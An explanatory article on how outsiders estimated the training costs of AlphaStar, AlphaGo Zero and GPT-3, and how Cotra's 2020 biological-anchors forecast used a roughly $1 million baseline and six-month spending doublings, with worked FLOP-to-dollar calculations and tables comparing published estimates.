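# Cost estimates for the largest AI training runs of 2019 and 2020

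## What is the cost of a training run, and why did a 2020 forecast need one?

The cost of a training run is what a developer spends on the computation that fits an AI model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. In 2019 and 2020 a few companies carried out the largest runs, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind. Their papers on systems such as GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model), AlphaStar (DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II) and AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go) usually described the hardware but rarely gave the cost, so people outside the companies estimated it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used one such estimate to forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world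 comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Her projection started from the spending on the most expensive run she knew of.

### Counting the computation

Training replaces hand-written instructions with trial and error. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a program that tells photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Nobody can write down exact rules for that, so a developer feeds a million labelled photographs to a network whose parameters start out random, and after each one a training algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters towards the right answer. A training run is one continuous process of this kind. Developers usually do many small runs to test ideas, and some large runs fail. Cost estimates mostly cover the final run, which produces the published model.

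Every nudge consists of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying two numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation. A FLOP count measures an amount of work, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses FLOP for the size of a run and FLOP/s for the power of the hardware.

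*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published by the European Union's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate a training run's total FLOP. The parameter-based method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of the advertised peak speed that the run achieved. Utilisation is always well below 100%, because a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

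OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* includes an estimate of the compute used to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. According to the AlexNet paper, training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. OpenAI multiplied 2 cards by each card's peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s, by 5.5 days and by 0.33, and got about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 0.33 was OpenAI's guess, from its own experience, at the fraction of peak speed that GPUs (graphics processing units, the NVIDIA chips on which most AI training ran) usually reach. OpenAI used this figure for GPUs wherever it had nothing better. If AlexNet's cards had run at 50% of their peak, the total would be about one and a half times as large.

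### From FLOP to dollars

An estimator who starts from a FLOP total runs the same calculation backwards to get chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one hour's use of one chip, and then attaches a price:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Suppose a hypothetical run needs 9 × 10²² FLOP and uses chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 25% utilisation. Each chip performs 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, or 9 × 10¹⁶ per hour, so the run takes a million chip-hours, for instance 1,000 chips for about six weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $2 million. At that price and utilisation, a dollar buys 4.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

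Utilisation has a large effect here. At 50% the same run needs half the chip-hours and costs $1 million. But it matters only where the developer published a FLOP total. If a paper gives the number of chips and the number of days, the estimator can multiply them and go straight to the second formula, and no guess about utilisation enters the dollar figure at all. (It still enters the FLOP per dollar.)

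The price per chip-hour can stand for different things. A cloud rental price, such as the invented $2, is what an outside customer pays a cloud provider, at list price or with a discount. Amortised hardware cost is the share of the chips' purchase price that the run uses up, given their working life. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, calculate that share from the rate at which chips lose value as better ones appear, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after twelve months. If each chip in the invented run cost $25,000, including its share of the servers and the network, one chip-hour uses up about $0.92 and the whole run about $920,000. Capital outlay is the full purchase price of the cluster, which is $25 million for the 1,000 chips. The developer still owns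 the cluster when the run ends.

These figures differ just as widely for real models. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on amortised hardware and energy. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, they estimated $40 million on the amortised basis but $800 million to acquire the hardware.

An all-in project cost is higher than the cost of the final run, on either the rental or the amortised basis, because it adds experiments, failed runs, staff and data. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run. For the four models they examined closely, among them GPT-3, pay for researchers and engineers made up 29% to 49% of the total, counting equity. That total excluded the cost of acquiring training data.

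### What the developers left out

To use the formula, an outsider needs a price and either the amount of hardware time or the total FLOP. Developers often published these quantities, but in different units. The GPT-3 paper gave a total in FLOP. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days on a single V100, an NVIDIA GPU. Google gave figures for its translation system GShard in "core-years" on TPUs, its own accelerator chips. A commenter on the post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* converted several such figures into FLOP, assuming 33% utilisation throughout.

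TPU counts are also ambiguous, because "a TPU" can mean one chip or a board of four. A reader who picks the wrong meaning will miscount the chips by a factor of four, even before applying a price.

Sometimes a quantity needed for the estimate was also missing. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero did not give the number of machines used for self-play, which took up most of the computation. The post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) infers this number using an assumed average of 211 moves per game, then prices the computation at $6.50 per TPU-hour, Google's quoted rental rate in March 2018. DeepMind probably did not pay this rate, which was for outside customers.

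Developers kept the prices they paid private. According to Cottier and colleagues, developers usually own their training hardware or rent it under private agreements, so public rental rates tend to overstate what they pay. TPUs have no purchase price because Google has never sold them. For the third-generation TPU, which dates from 2018, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of $2,591 and found that an equivalent GPU sold for $10,742. They used the geometric mean, $5,276. That is a sensible compromise, but the higher figure is about four times the lower one, so the amortised cost of any run on those chips is also uncertain.

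AlphaGo Zero dates from 2017 but belongs among the runs of 2019 and 2020 because it was still one of the largest publicly known. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, reported OpenAI's finding that it used about 300,000 times the computation of AlexNet, or roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For AlphaStar, from 2019, a commenter on *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* gave a figure of 2.02 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero, assuming that each of AlphaStar's TPUs was a board of four chips. If they were single chips, AlphaStar's total drops to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a third of AlphaGo Zero's.

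### Where a cost enters the forecast

Cotra (2020) released her forecast, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that it might well contain errors. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described "transformative" AI as AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Because that event is hard to forecast directly, she used as a proxy the date when someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would bring it about if many copies were at work. She acknowledged that several specialised models might bring it about sooner, or that a shortage of suitable training data might delay it after the computation had become affordable.

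One half of the biological anchors model is an estimate of the FLOP needed to train such an AI model with 2020 algorithms. Cotra based this estimate on biology. She put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 10²⁴ FLOP over the 30 years from infancy to adulthood. Artificial systems learn less efficiently than people, so her estimate on this "lifetime anchor" was higher, around 10²⁸ FLOP in Epoch AI's summary. The highest anchor, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is for the case where a developer has to repeat the work of evolution since the first neurons. Four other anchors lie between these two, and most of them combine the brain's speed with the trend in how much data neural networks need as they grow. Together, her estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude.

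The other half of the model is the FLOP that someone could afford in a given year:

affordable FLOP = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar

Over time, each dollar buys more FLOP, better algorithms reduce the FLOP required, and spending grows. The probability that training is affordable in a given year is the probability that the required FLOP has fallen below the affordable FLOP. Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, wrote that at the prices of the time, it would have cost around a million trillion dollars to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where each attempt takes days, weeks or months. In the forecast, spending on a single run eventually reaches about a trillion dollars, so cheaper computing and better algorithms together would have to cut the cost by a factor of a million.

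The forecast needed the cost of a training run in 2019 or 2020 as a starting point for its curve of future spending. Cotra's baseline was her estimate for the most expensive run in the published literature, about $1 million for the final run of AlphaStar. From there, spending climbs steeply until 2025 and then more slowly, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. An error of a factor of three in the baseline is small beside a requirement that is uncertain by 22 orders of magnitude, and it barely affects the distant part of the forecast, because every version of the curve ends at the same ceiling. The near term is more sensitive. Cotra told Filan that putting current spending at $100 billion instead of $1 billion would raise the probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Any dispute over the price of AlphaStar would change the baseline by far less than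 that, so it should also have a smaller effect on the forecast.

Spending and FLOP per dollar also have to be based on the same kind of price. The invented run above cost $2 million at cloud rates, or 4.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar, and $920,000 in amortised hardware, or 9.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar. Someone who multiplied the cloud cost by the amortised FLOP per dollar would conclude that the developer could afford about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice what the run used.

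## What starting figure did the 2020 forecast use?

Cotra's starting figure, $1 million for AlphaStar, covered only published runs. In Part 4 of her draft report, she guessed that the largest run for an unreleased or proprietary model was "already ~2-8x larger than AlphaStar's ~1.3e23" FLOP and cost about $2–8 million. Her example was a language model behind Google Assistant or Google Translate. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament, quotes the passage.

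Cotra's report has two starting levels, $1 million for published runs and $2–8 million for all runs. Her projection covers all runs. She expected a delay between the first completed run of a given size and the first published one, and wrote that "my forecasts are about the former". The $1 million is based on AlphaStar, and she multiplied AlphaStar's figures to get the $2–8 million, so any error in AlphaStar's FLOP count or price would affect both.

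### Where the $1 million comes from

AlphaStar ran on Google's TPUs, but Cotra's price is for the same amount of arithmetic on rented V100s. In a 2022 update that Hadshar quotes, she said she had used the V100's rental price, about $1 an hour, and assumed that a run achieves about a third of the chip's peak speed. For the low-precision matrix arithmetic that makes up most of training, NVIDIA advertised a peak of between 1.1 and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, depending on the version of the chip. With the lower value:

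FLOP per GPU-hour = 1.1 × 10¹⁴ × 1/3 × 3,600 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷

At $1 per GPU-hour, a dollar buys about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that rate, AlphaStar's 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP would take a million GPU-hours and cost $1 million. The estimate of $2–8 million for unreleased runs uses the same rate.

Other passages use nearly the same rate. In Part 3 of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates that training a model to pick up a new video game as quickly as a person would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, using a rounded 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. A few pages later she prices a smaller hypothetical run at $2.25 million. Multiplying the factors she lists gives 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so she must have used about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

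In a footnote to the video-game example, Cotra calls 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar optimistic even for a well-optimised run in 2020 and "definitely too optimistic for earlier time periods". AlphaStar dates from 2019, so by that reasoning $1 million is too low an estimate of what its computation would have cost an outside customer at the time. If a dollar bought half the assumed amount of computation in 2019, the estimate would be $2 million.

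Her 2022 update includes a correction in the other direction. Big companies, she wrote, get computing at a half to a third of the rental price she had used, which would lower AlphaStar's cost to roughly $330,000–500,000. The update's two other corrections barely affect that estimate. The A100, the V100's successor, was two to three times as powerful per dollar, but NVIDIA released it only in 2020, after AlphaStar's run, and utilisation had risen from a third to perhaps a half. Together, the three corrections multiply the FLOP that a dollar buys by 6 to 13.

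The FLOP count is also uncertain. The commenter's figure of 2.02 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar assumes boards of four chips. At Cotra's rate, that much computation would cost about $1.6 million, or about $400,000 assuming single chips instead.

An error in the hourly price does not change the amount of computation the projection starts from. Multiplying $1 million by 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives AlphaStar's 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and halving the price would halve the dollar figure and double the FLOP per dollar. The price does affect later steps that use budgets estimated independently of it, such as what a technology company could afford in 2025, because a fixed budget buys more computation at a lower price.

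### GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero

By July 2020, the date on Cotra's draft, AlphaStar was no longer the largest published training run. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in May, and its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 2.4 times Cotra's figure for AlphaStar, which would cost $2.4 million at her rate. AlphaGo Zero, at roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, would cost about $1.2 million, slightly more than AlphaStar. These estimates all use the same price for rented V100s, and estimates based on other hardware and prices differ a good deal.

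In Part 3, Cotra cites GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and converts them into about 3,000 years of human reading. She cites this alongside AlphaStar's 400,000 years of StarCraft play to show how much more experience these systems need than people do. She mentions AlphaGo Zero in the same document as an example of a training method. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* puts the compute costs of GPT-3, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar "in the low millions of dollars" each, with Cotra's supplementary material as the main source.

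She may have written the passage on spending before the GPT-3 paper appeared. Using GPT-3 instead of AlphaStar would raise the published baseline from $1 million to $2.4 million. That is a small change for a forecast that runs to the end of the century, but it affects how to read her guess about unpublished runs. By the time she circulated the draft, OpenAI had published a run as large as the lower end of her estimate for unpublished ones. If unpublished runs were still 2 to 8 times as large as the largest published one, they would have cost about $5–19 million.

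### From $1 million to $1 billion

Cotra expected spending to rise fast. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she called it "quite likely" that somebody would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Her figure for 2025 was $1 billion.

The last of these matters most to the model. Hadshar lists the model's spending inputs as the cost of the most expensive run in 2025 and a doubling time for the years after. AlphaStar's cost therefore affects the forecast indirectly, by making $1 billion in 2025 seem more or less plausible.

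Cotra gave two reasons for the $1 billion. First, reaching it would take a doubling of spending about every six months, which she considered consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. Second, she thought that, given the enthusiasm for deep learning, several companies would have the budget for runs costing a few hundred million dollars even if they could show little more than promising research results. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did have the money, as each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. But a few hundred million dollars is closer to the $300 million in her conservative forecast than to $1 billion.

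The six-month doubling time is right if spending starts at $1 million, because a thousandfold increase takes almost exactly ten doublings, or five years, from mid-2020 to mid-2025. Her other figures fit less well. The table gives the doubling time needed to reach each of her targets from four levels of spending in mid-2020. The first three levels are hers. Starting from the fourth, $10 million, spending that doubles every six months hits both of the early targets.

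| Spending on the largest run, mid-2020 | To reach $20 million by end of 2020 | To reach $80 million by end of 2021 | To reach $1 billion by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.4 months | 2.8 months | 6.0 months |
| $2 million | 1.8 months | 3.4 months | 6.7 months |
| $8 million | 4.5 months | 5.4 months | 8.6 months |
| $10 million | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 9.0 months |

If the cost doubles every six months, a starting figure of $8 million grows to $16 million at the end of 2020 and $64 million at the end of 2021, which is close enough to her round-number forecasts. Starting from $2 million gives $4 million and $16 million, a fifth of what she expected. So her early forecasts make sense only if the most expensive unpublished run in mid-2020 cost at least as much as the top of her range. The $5–19 million estimate from scaling up GPT-3 would fit better.

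The early targets also fit poorly with the later one. If spending reached $80 million at the end of 2021 and kept doubling every six months, it would pass $1 billion in the autumn of 2023. To reach $1 billion only in mid-2025, spending would have to slow to about one doubling a year. Cotra wrote "at least" for both early targets, and higher values would leave even less growth for the later years. Her four numbers don't follow a single growth rate, and six months is the average doubling time starting from the published $1 million.

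According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra said she had spent most of her time estimating how much computation transformative AI would need, and relatively little on hardware prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend. In her 2022 update, she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was "a little less likely" because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard.

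### The trend in "AI and Compute"

Hadshar traces Cotra's "recent pace" to OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute", which gave a growth rate for the computation in the largest training runs from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Hadshar gives the doubling time as 3.6 months. A later report, also titled *AI and Compute*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives 3.4 months. The 300,000-fold increase between the two systems is about 18 doublings, which would take a little over five years at 3.4 months each.

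OpenAI's trend is measured in FLOP, but Cotra needed a figure in dollars. Some of the growth in computation came from better hardware, at no extra cost to developers. Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every two and a half years, or twice in five years. Computation that doubles every 3.4 months doubles between 17 and 18 times in five years, so spending would have to double between 15 and 16 times. Starting from $1 million in 2020, a single run would then cost about $50 billion in 2025. Cotra's forecast had only ten doublings of spending, which together with the two doublings of FLOP per dollar make twelve doublings of computation in five years, or one every five months.

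It is also unclear how much of the growth before 2018 came from higher spending, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, which warns against attributing to spending everything that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) cannot explain. In those years developers moved from general-purpose processors to GPUs, and then to chips such as Google's TPU, and these brought large speed gains beyond those from Moore's law. The more of the trend that came from such gains, the less it supports a forecast of rising budgets. The growth could not continue for long in any case. The same source reports Carey's estimate that, if the trend continued, spending would reach 1% of US GDP between 3.5 and 10 years after 2018.

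Sources disagree about whether the trend was still running in 2020. CSET wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but the totals for the largest runs do not support this. GPT-3 came out about two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and used about twice the computation, whereas the trend would have produced about nine doublings in that time. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, against about ten between 2015 and 2018. It calculates that a run on the trend line in 2021 would have needed around 100 times the computation of GPT-3 and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. According to Hadshar, some forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued on similar grounds that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years.

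Cotra's claim about unpublished runs is a partial defence of the forecast, because someone could have spent more without publishing the run. But the claim relies on the least certain of her numbers.

Later analysis with more data lengthened the doubling time of computation to about six months, as Hadshar notes. Cotra's doubling time is also six months, but for spending rather than computation. At the revised rate, computation doubles ten times in five years. Cheaper FLOP account for two of those doublings, which leaves eight doublings of spending, a factor of 256. Starting from $1 million in mid-2020, the revised trend leads to about $260 million in mid-2025, close to Cotra's conservative $300 million. Starting from $2–8 million, it leads to between $0.5 billion and $2 billion. The revised trend is therefore compatible with $1 billion if the unpublished runs existed.

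Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* measured the growth in dollars directly. Across all the systems in the data, the cost of the final run rose by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, doubling about every 7.4 months. This is almost the same as the rate that follows from the revised computation trend. For large-scale systems since September 2015, the cost rose by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every 18 months. At that slower rate, spending grows tenfold in five years, so a start of $1 million would lead to $10 million in 2025, and a start of $8 million to $80 million. The large-scale systems are the closer comparison for Cotra's forecast because she was projecting the most expensive run.

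## What did GPT-3 cost to train?

At Cotra's rate of 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, GPT-3's final run cost about $2.4 million. Other estimates range up to more than $12 million. The estimates differ on how fast the chips ran and what an hour on one of them cost, but not on the amount of computation, which OpenAI published.

### The computation

According to OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. An outsider can use this figure and the 300 billion training tokens to check the parameter-based method against OpenAI's own total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

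For a language model like GPT-3, that method gives a rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token by multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the products, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. It takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP, because at every layer the algorithm has to calculate both the change to the parameters and the error to pass back to the previous layer.

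6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's total is a little lower because the exact number of parameters is 174.6 billion. The 300 billion tokens include repeats, so a passage the model processed three times counts three times. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, which together have about a seventh as many parameters as the large one. Cost estimates leave them out.

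### Lambda's $4.6 million

The best-known estimate came out within weeks of the paper. Chuan Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (June 2020), put the cost of a single run at $4.6 million. Li was chief science officer of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. The calculation has two steps:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 28 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 1.12 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 355 years on one V100

355 years × 8,760 hours × $1.50 per hour ≈ $4.66 million

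The first step gives about 3.1 million GPU-hours, and Li rounded the result of the second down to $4.6 million.

Li's estimate was not a best case, because it assumed that each V100 ran at 28 trillion FLOP/s, or 25% of the chip's peak. Li called this the V100's theoretical speed. The chip's ordinary circuits do 14 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and Li doubled this because 16-bit numbers take half the space. The V100 also has tensor cores, special circuits for matrix multiplication, with a peak of 112 trillion FLOP/s. Li mentioned these in a footnote but did not expect the full eightfold speed-up over the ordinary circuits, since real gains were usually a little under twofold for image models and at most fourfold for language models.

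The $4.6 million estimate may still have been too low. Li told the technology blog TechTalks that the calculation was "extremely simplified". Nobody can train GPT-3 on one GPU, and when thousands of GPUs share the work, they lose time passing data to each other. In practice, Li said, the run would cost more.

In the main text, Li described $1.50 per GPU-hour as the lowest three-year reserved price that Lambda could find, and in a footnote identified it as Lambda's own price, $12 an hour for a server with eight V100s. Lambda had a commercial interest in a calculation that named its service the cheapest on the market. According to TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy*, Amazon charged $10 to $30 an hour for a comparable server, depending on the customer's plan, or $1.25 to $3.75 per GPU-hour. So Lambda's price was near the bottom of the market, though perhaps not the lowest.

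### The hardware record

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gave hardware figures for GPT-3 ten months after Lambda's estimate. The paper, by researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, studied the energy used to train five large language models, with the GPT-3 measurements supplied by OpenAI. It reported that GPT-3 trained on 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, and that each chip achieved 24.6 trillion FLOP/s out of a peak of 125 trillion.

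That is a utilisation of 20%. Li guessed 28 trillion FLOP/s without access to the machines, which was only 14% too high. Cotra assumed a third of a slightly lower peak, or about 37 trillion FLOP/s, which is 50% more than OpenAI measured.

The number of GPU-hours follows in two ways:

10,000 chips × 14.8 days × 24 hours ≈ 3.55 million GPU-hours

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (24.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 3,600) ≈ 3.55 million GPU-hours

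This is probably not independent confirmation. Patterson and colleagues most likely started from 10,000 chips and calculated how many days the run must have taken. They wrote that OpenAI had measured the chips' speed and power, the total FLOP and the data centre's energy overhead, but they did not list the number of chips or the length of the run among the measurements. Their energy figure of 1,287 megawatt-hours also suggests that they calculated the length. A run of exactly 14.8 days would have used 1,289 megawatt-hours, while dividing the total FLOP by the speed, without rounding to 14.8 days, gives 1,287.

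The figure of 10,000 GPUs may describe the whole machine rather than the part used to train GPT-3. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* mentions a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs that Microsoft and OpenAI had created, and OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster provided by Microsoft. If that was the same machine and the run used only a quarter of it, training took about 59 days. The cost would be the same, because 2,500 chips running for 59 days also add up to 3.55 million GPU-hours. Lost time would affect the cost more. The 3.55 million is calculated from FLOP and speed, which leaves out hours when chips sat idle after a crash or repeated lost work, so it is closer to a minimum than to a central estimate.

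Even so, the record for GPT-3 is much firmer than most of what outsiders had to work with. Patterson and colleagues also re-examined an earlier outside estimate of the energy Google had used in an automated search for a better network design. That estimate was 18.7 times too high, even for a data centre of average efficiency, because the estimators assumed that Google had trained full-size models during the search, when it had used small stand-ins. OpenAI published the amount of computation used to train the full-size GPT-3, so an error that large is hard to make.

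### Pricing the GPU-hours

At Cotra's rate of $1 an hour, 3.55 million GPU-hours cost about $3.6 million, compared with $2.4 million at her assumed speed. They cost $5.3 million at Lambda's rate of $1.50 and $13.3 million at $3.75, the top of Amazon's range. Cotra later corrected her rate, saying that big companies pay a third to a half of $1, which would bring the cost down to $1.2–1.8 million.

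Which of these estimates is right depends on the customer. A three-year price requires a three-year commitment, which for 10,000 GPUs at $1.50 an hour comes to about $394 million, and nobody would commit to that for a two-week run. An outsider who wanted to train GPT-3 once in 2020 would have paid closer to $13.3 million, if any provider had 10,000 connected V100s to spare. Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, provided OpenAI with a cluster on which it could run one project after another. A long-term rate is therefore the better comparison for OpenAI, which may have paid even less.

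A third kind of estimate is based on the purchase price of the hardware. TechTalks put the price of a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight V100s, at about $130,000. At that price, 10,000 GPUs would cost about $160 million, not counting the network between the servers or any bulk discount. If the servers lose value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, depreciation comes to about $0.60 per GPU-hour, or about $2.1 million for the whole run.

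Electricity adds little to the cost. The 1,287 megawatt-hours cover processors, memory and fans, plus a further 10% for running the building. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, they cost about $90,000, or 4% of the amortised hardware cost. At twice that price, the bill is still below $200,000. Cloud rental prices already include electricity, so it should be added only to the amortised hardware cost, which brings that estimate to about $2.2 million.

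### The $12 million figure

VentureBeat published a higher figure before Lambda's estimate became well known. In the week after OpenAI published the paper, it wrote that GPT-3 had cost "an estimated $12 million to train", without saying who had made the estimate or how. Later in 2020, the blog TechTalks estimated that the whole project had cost $11.5 million to $27.6 million, excluding salaries. It started with Li's $4.6 million for the final run and added the cost of research and trial runs, which an expert had told the blog was 1.5 to five times as much. The lower end is close to VentureBeat's $12 million, but it covers more than the final run, and VentureBeat had published its figure months earlier.

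A simpler explanation for the $12 million is that it was a cloud rental price. VentureBeat also called the sum "$12 million in compute credits", and cloud providers give customers such credits to spend on computing time, which suggests a rental price. At $3.75 per GPU-hour, Amazon's highest rate and its price for customers without a long commitment, Li's 3.1 million GPU-hours cost $11.7 million. Anyone who combined that price with the paper's FLOP total and a realistic speed for the V100 would have got roughly $12 million. This is only a reconstruction, but it needs no unusual assumptions.

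The $12 million figure is a sound estimate of the run's list price for an outside customer, but it is probably several times more than the run cost OpenAI or Microsoft. Later writers did not distinguish between the two costs. Paul Barba, in *Are We a $1B Investment Away from General AI?*, gave the cost as $4–12 million, a range that may simply span the two published figures. Last Week in AI suggested that GPT-3 could easily have cost 10 or 20 million dollars because it needed so many GPUs and so much data.

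### What it cost to make GPT-3, and to make it again

In 2022 Ben Cottier, who later estimated training costs for Epoch AI, asked both what OpenAI had spent and what somebody else would have to spend to build an equivalent model. His formula for the final run starts from the FLOP total:

cost = FLOP × rental price per FLOP at peak speed × discount factor ÷ utilisation

The rental price is what customers pay without a commitment. The discount factor is 1 for those customers, 0.63 for a one-year commitment on Google's cloud, and 0.3 for a developer that owns its hardware. The 70% discount for owners was a simplifying assumption. To estimate the whole project's computing, Cottier multiplied the final run's computing by about three, with a range of two to five, based on his intuition and one expert's opinion.

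For GPT-3 he estimated $12 million for the final run, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million. As for most models, he set the interval at 0.4 to 2.7 times the central estimate. This overstates the uncertainty for GPT-3, because the FLOP total and the speed are both known fairly well and almost all the remaining doubt is about the price.

Cottier's $12 million estimate matches VentureBeat's but should not be counted as independent confirmation. He put GPT-3's utilisation at 21%, which gives 3.3 million GPU-hours at about $3.60 each. That rate is close to the top of Amazon's range, so it apparently includes no discount. If $12 million is the undiscounted price, Cottier's own factor for owned hardware would reduce it to $3.6 million, which is below his interval. His later estimates, published by Epoch AI in January 2023, were based on a trend in how much computation GPUs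 deliver for their price. The most expensive of the 124 systems was Google's language model Minerva, at $3.27 million, so his estimate for GPT-3 must be lower. Cottier warned that true costs could be several times larger or smaller, but the later method is the better guide to what a company with its own machines spends, and the earlier $12 million should not be read as an estimate of that.

He estimated that all the computing in the GPT-3 project cost $49 million, with an interval of $15 million to $130 million. Multiplying his central values, three and $12 million, gives only $36 million. The difference probably arises because he multiplied whole ranges. Both ranges stretch further upwards than downwards, so the average of their product is higher than the product of their central values. Treating both ranges as lognormal distributions, which have this shape, gives an average of about $50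 million.

Cottier's example of a successful replication was OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that Meta published in May 2022 with the stated aim of reproducing GPT-3. He estimated $1.7 million for its final run (interval $1.5 million to $2.3 million) and $6 million for all the project's computing ($4 million to $10 million). His figure for the final run was about a seventh of his figure for GPT-3. Most of the saving came from Meta's use of A100 chips, which had a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and in 2022 cost about as much per hour on Google's cloud as V100s. At the 47% utilisation Meta reported, each GPU-hour did about 5.6 times as much computation as in OpenAI's run.

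Cottier also worked out how far the cost of a replication could vary in 2022. The two extremes show how much the formula depends on the team:

- An inexperienced team rents A100s from Google without a discount and reaches 20% utilisation. The run costs about $4.1 million. If the team has to go back to earlier checkpoints so often that it wastes half its computing, the cost doubles to $8.1 million.
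- An expert team owns its chips, reaches 50% utilisation and finishes in one uninterrupted run. At rental prices this would cost $1.6 million, and with the 70% discount it costs about $0.5 million.

An experienced team also spends less before the final run because it needs fewer experiments. Cottier thought a leading AI company could replicate GPT-3 on a total computing budget of about $2 million, while four people with two years' combined experience of large language models would need about $10 million.

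Researchers could also save money by training a smaller model on more text. In 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. They implied that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it had processed. Cottier used them to find the cheapest model with the same predicted error, which would have 15 billion parameters and train on 1.17 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6, training it would take 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's total. He estimated the cost at $0.96 million on rented chips and $0.29 million on owned ones. Models with the same predicted error may still perform differently on particular tasks.

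OpenAI could not get any of these later prices in 2020, so the V100 figures are the relevant baseline for what the most expensive run cost at the time. At the measured speed, they range from about $2 million for owned hardware to about $13 million for a customer paying Amazon's highest price. At a long-term rental price, the cost is about $5 million, slightly above Lambda's estimate. In the table, speeds are in trillions of FLOP per second per chip, and a dash means the estimator gave no figure.

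| Who made the estimate | Price basis | Assumed speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rate, applied to GPT-3 | V100 rental at $1.00 an hour | 37 | $2.4 million |
| Li, June 2020 | V100 rental at Lambda's $1.50 an hour | 28 | $4.6 million |
| VentureBeat, June 2020 | Unstated, probably cloud rental | – | $12 million |
| TechTalks, 2020 | Lambda's estimate plus research computing | 28 | $11.5–27.6 million |
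| Last Week in AI | Unstated | – | $10–20 million |
| GPU-hours from Patterson and colleagues | V100 rental at $1.00 an hour | 24.6 | $3.6 million |
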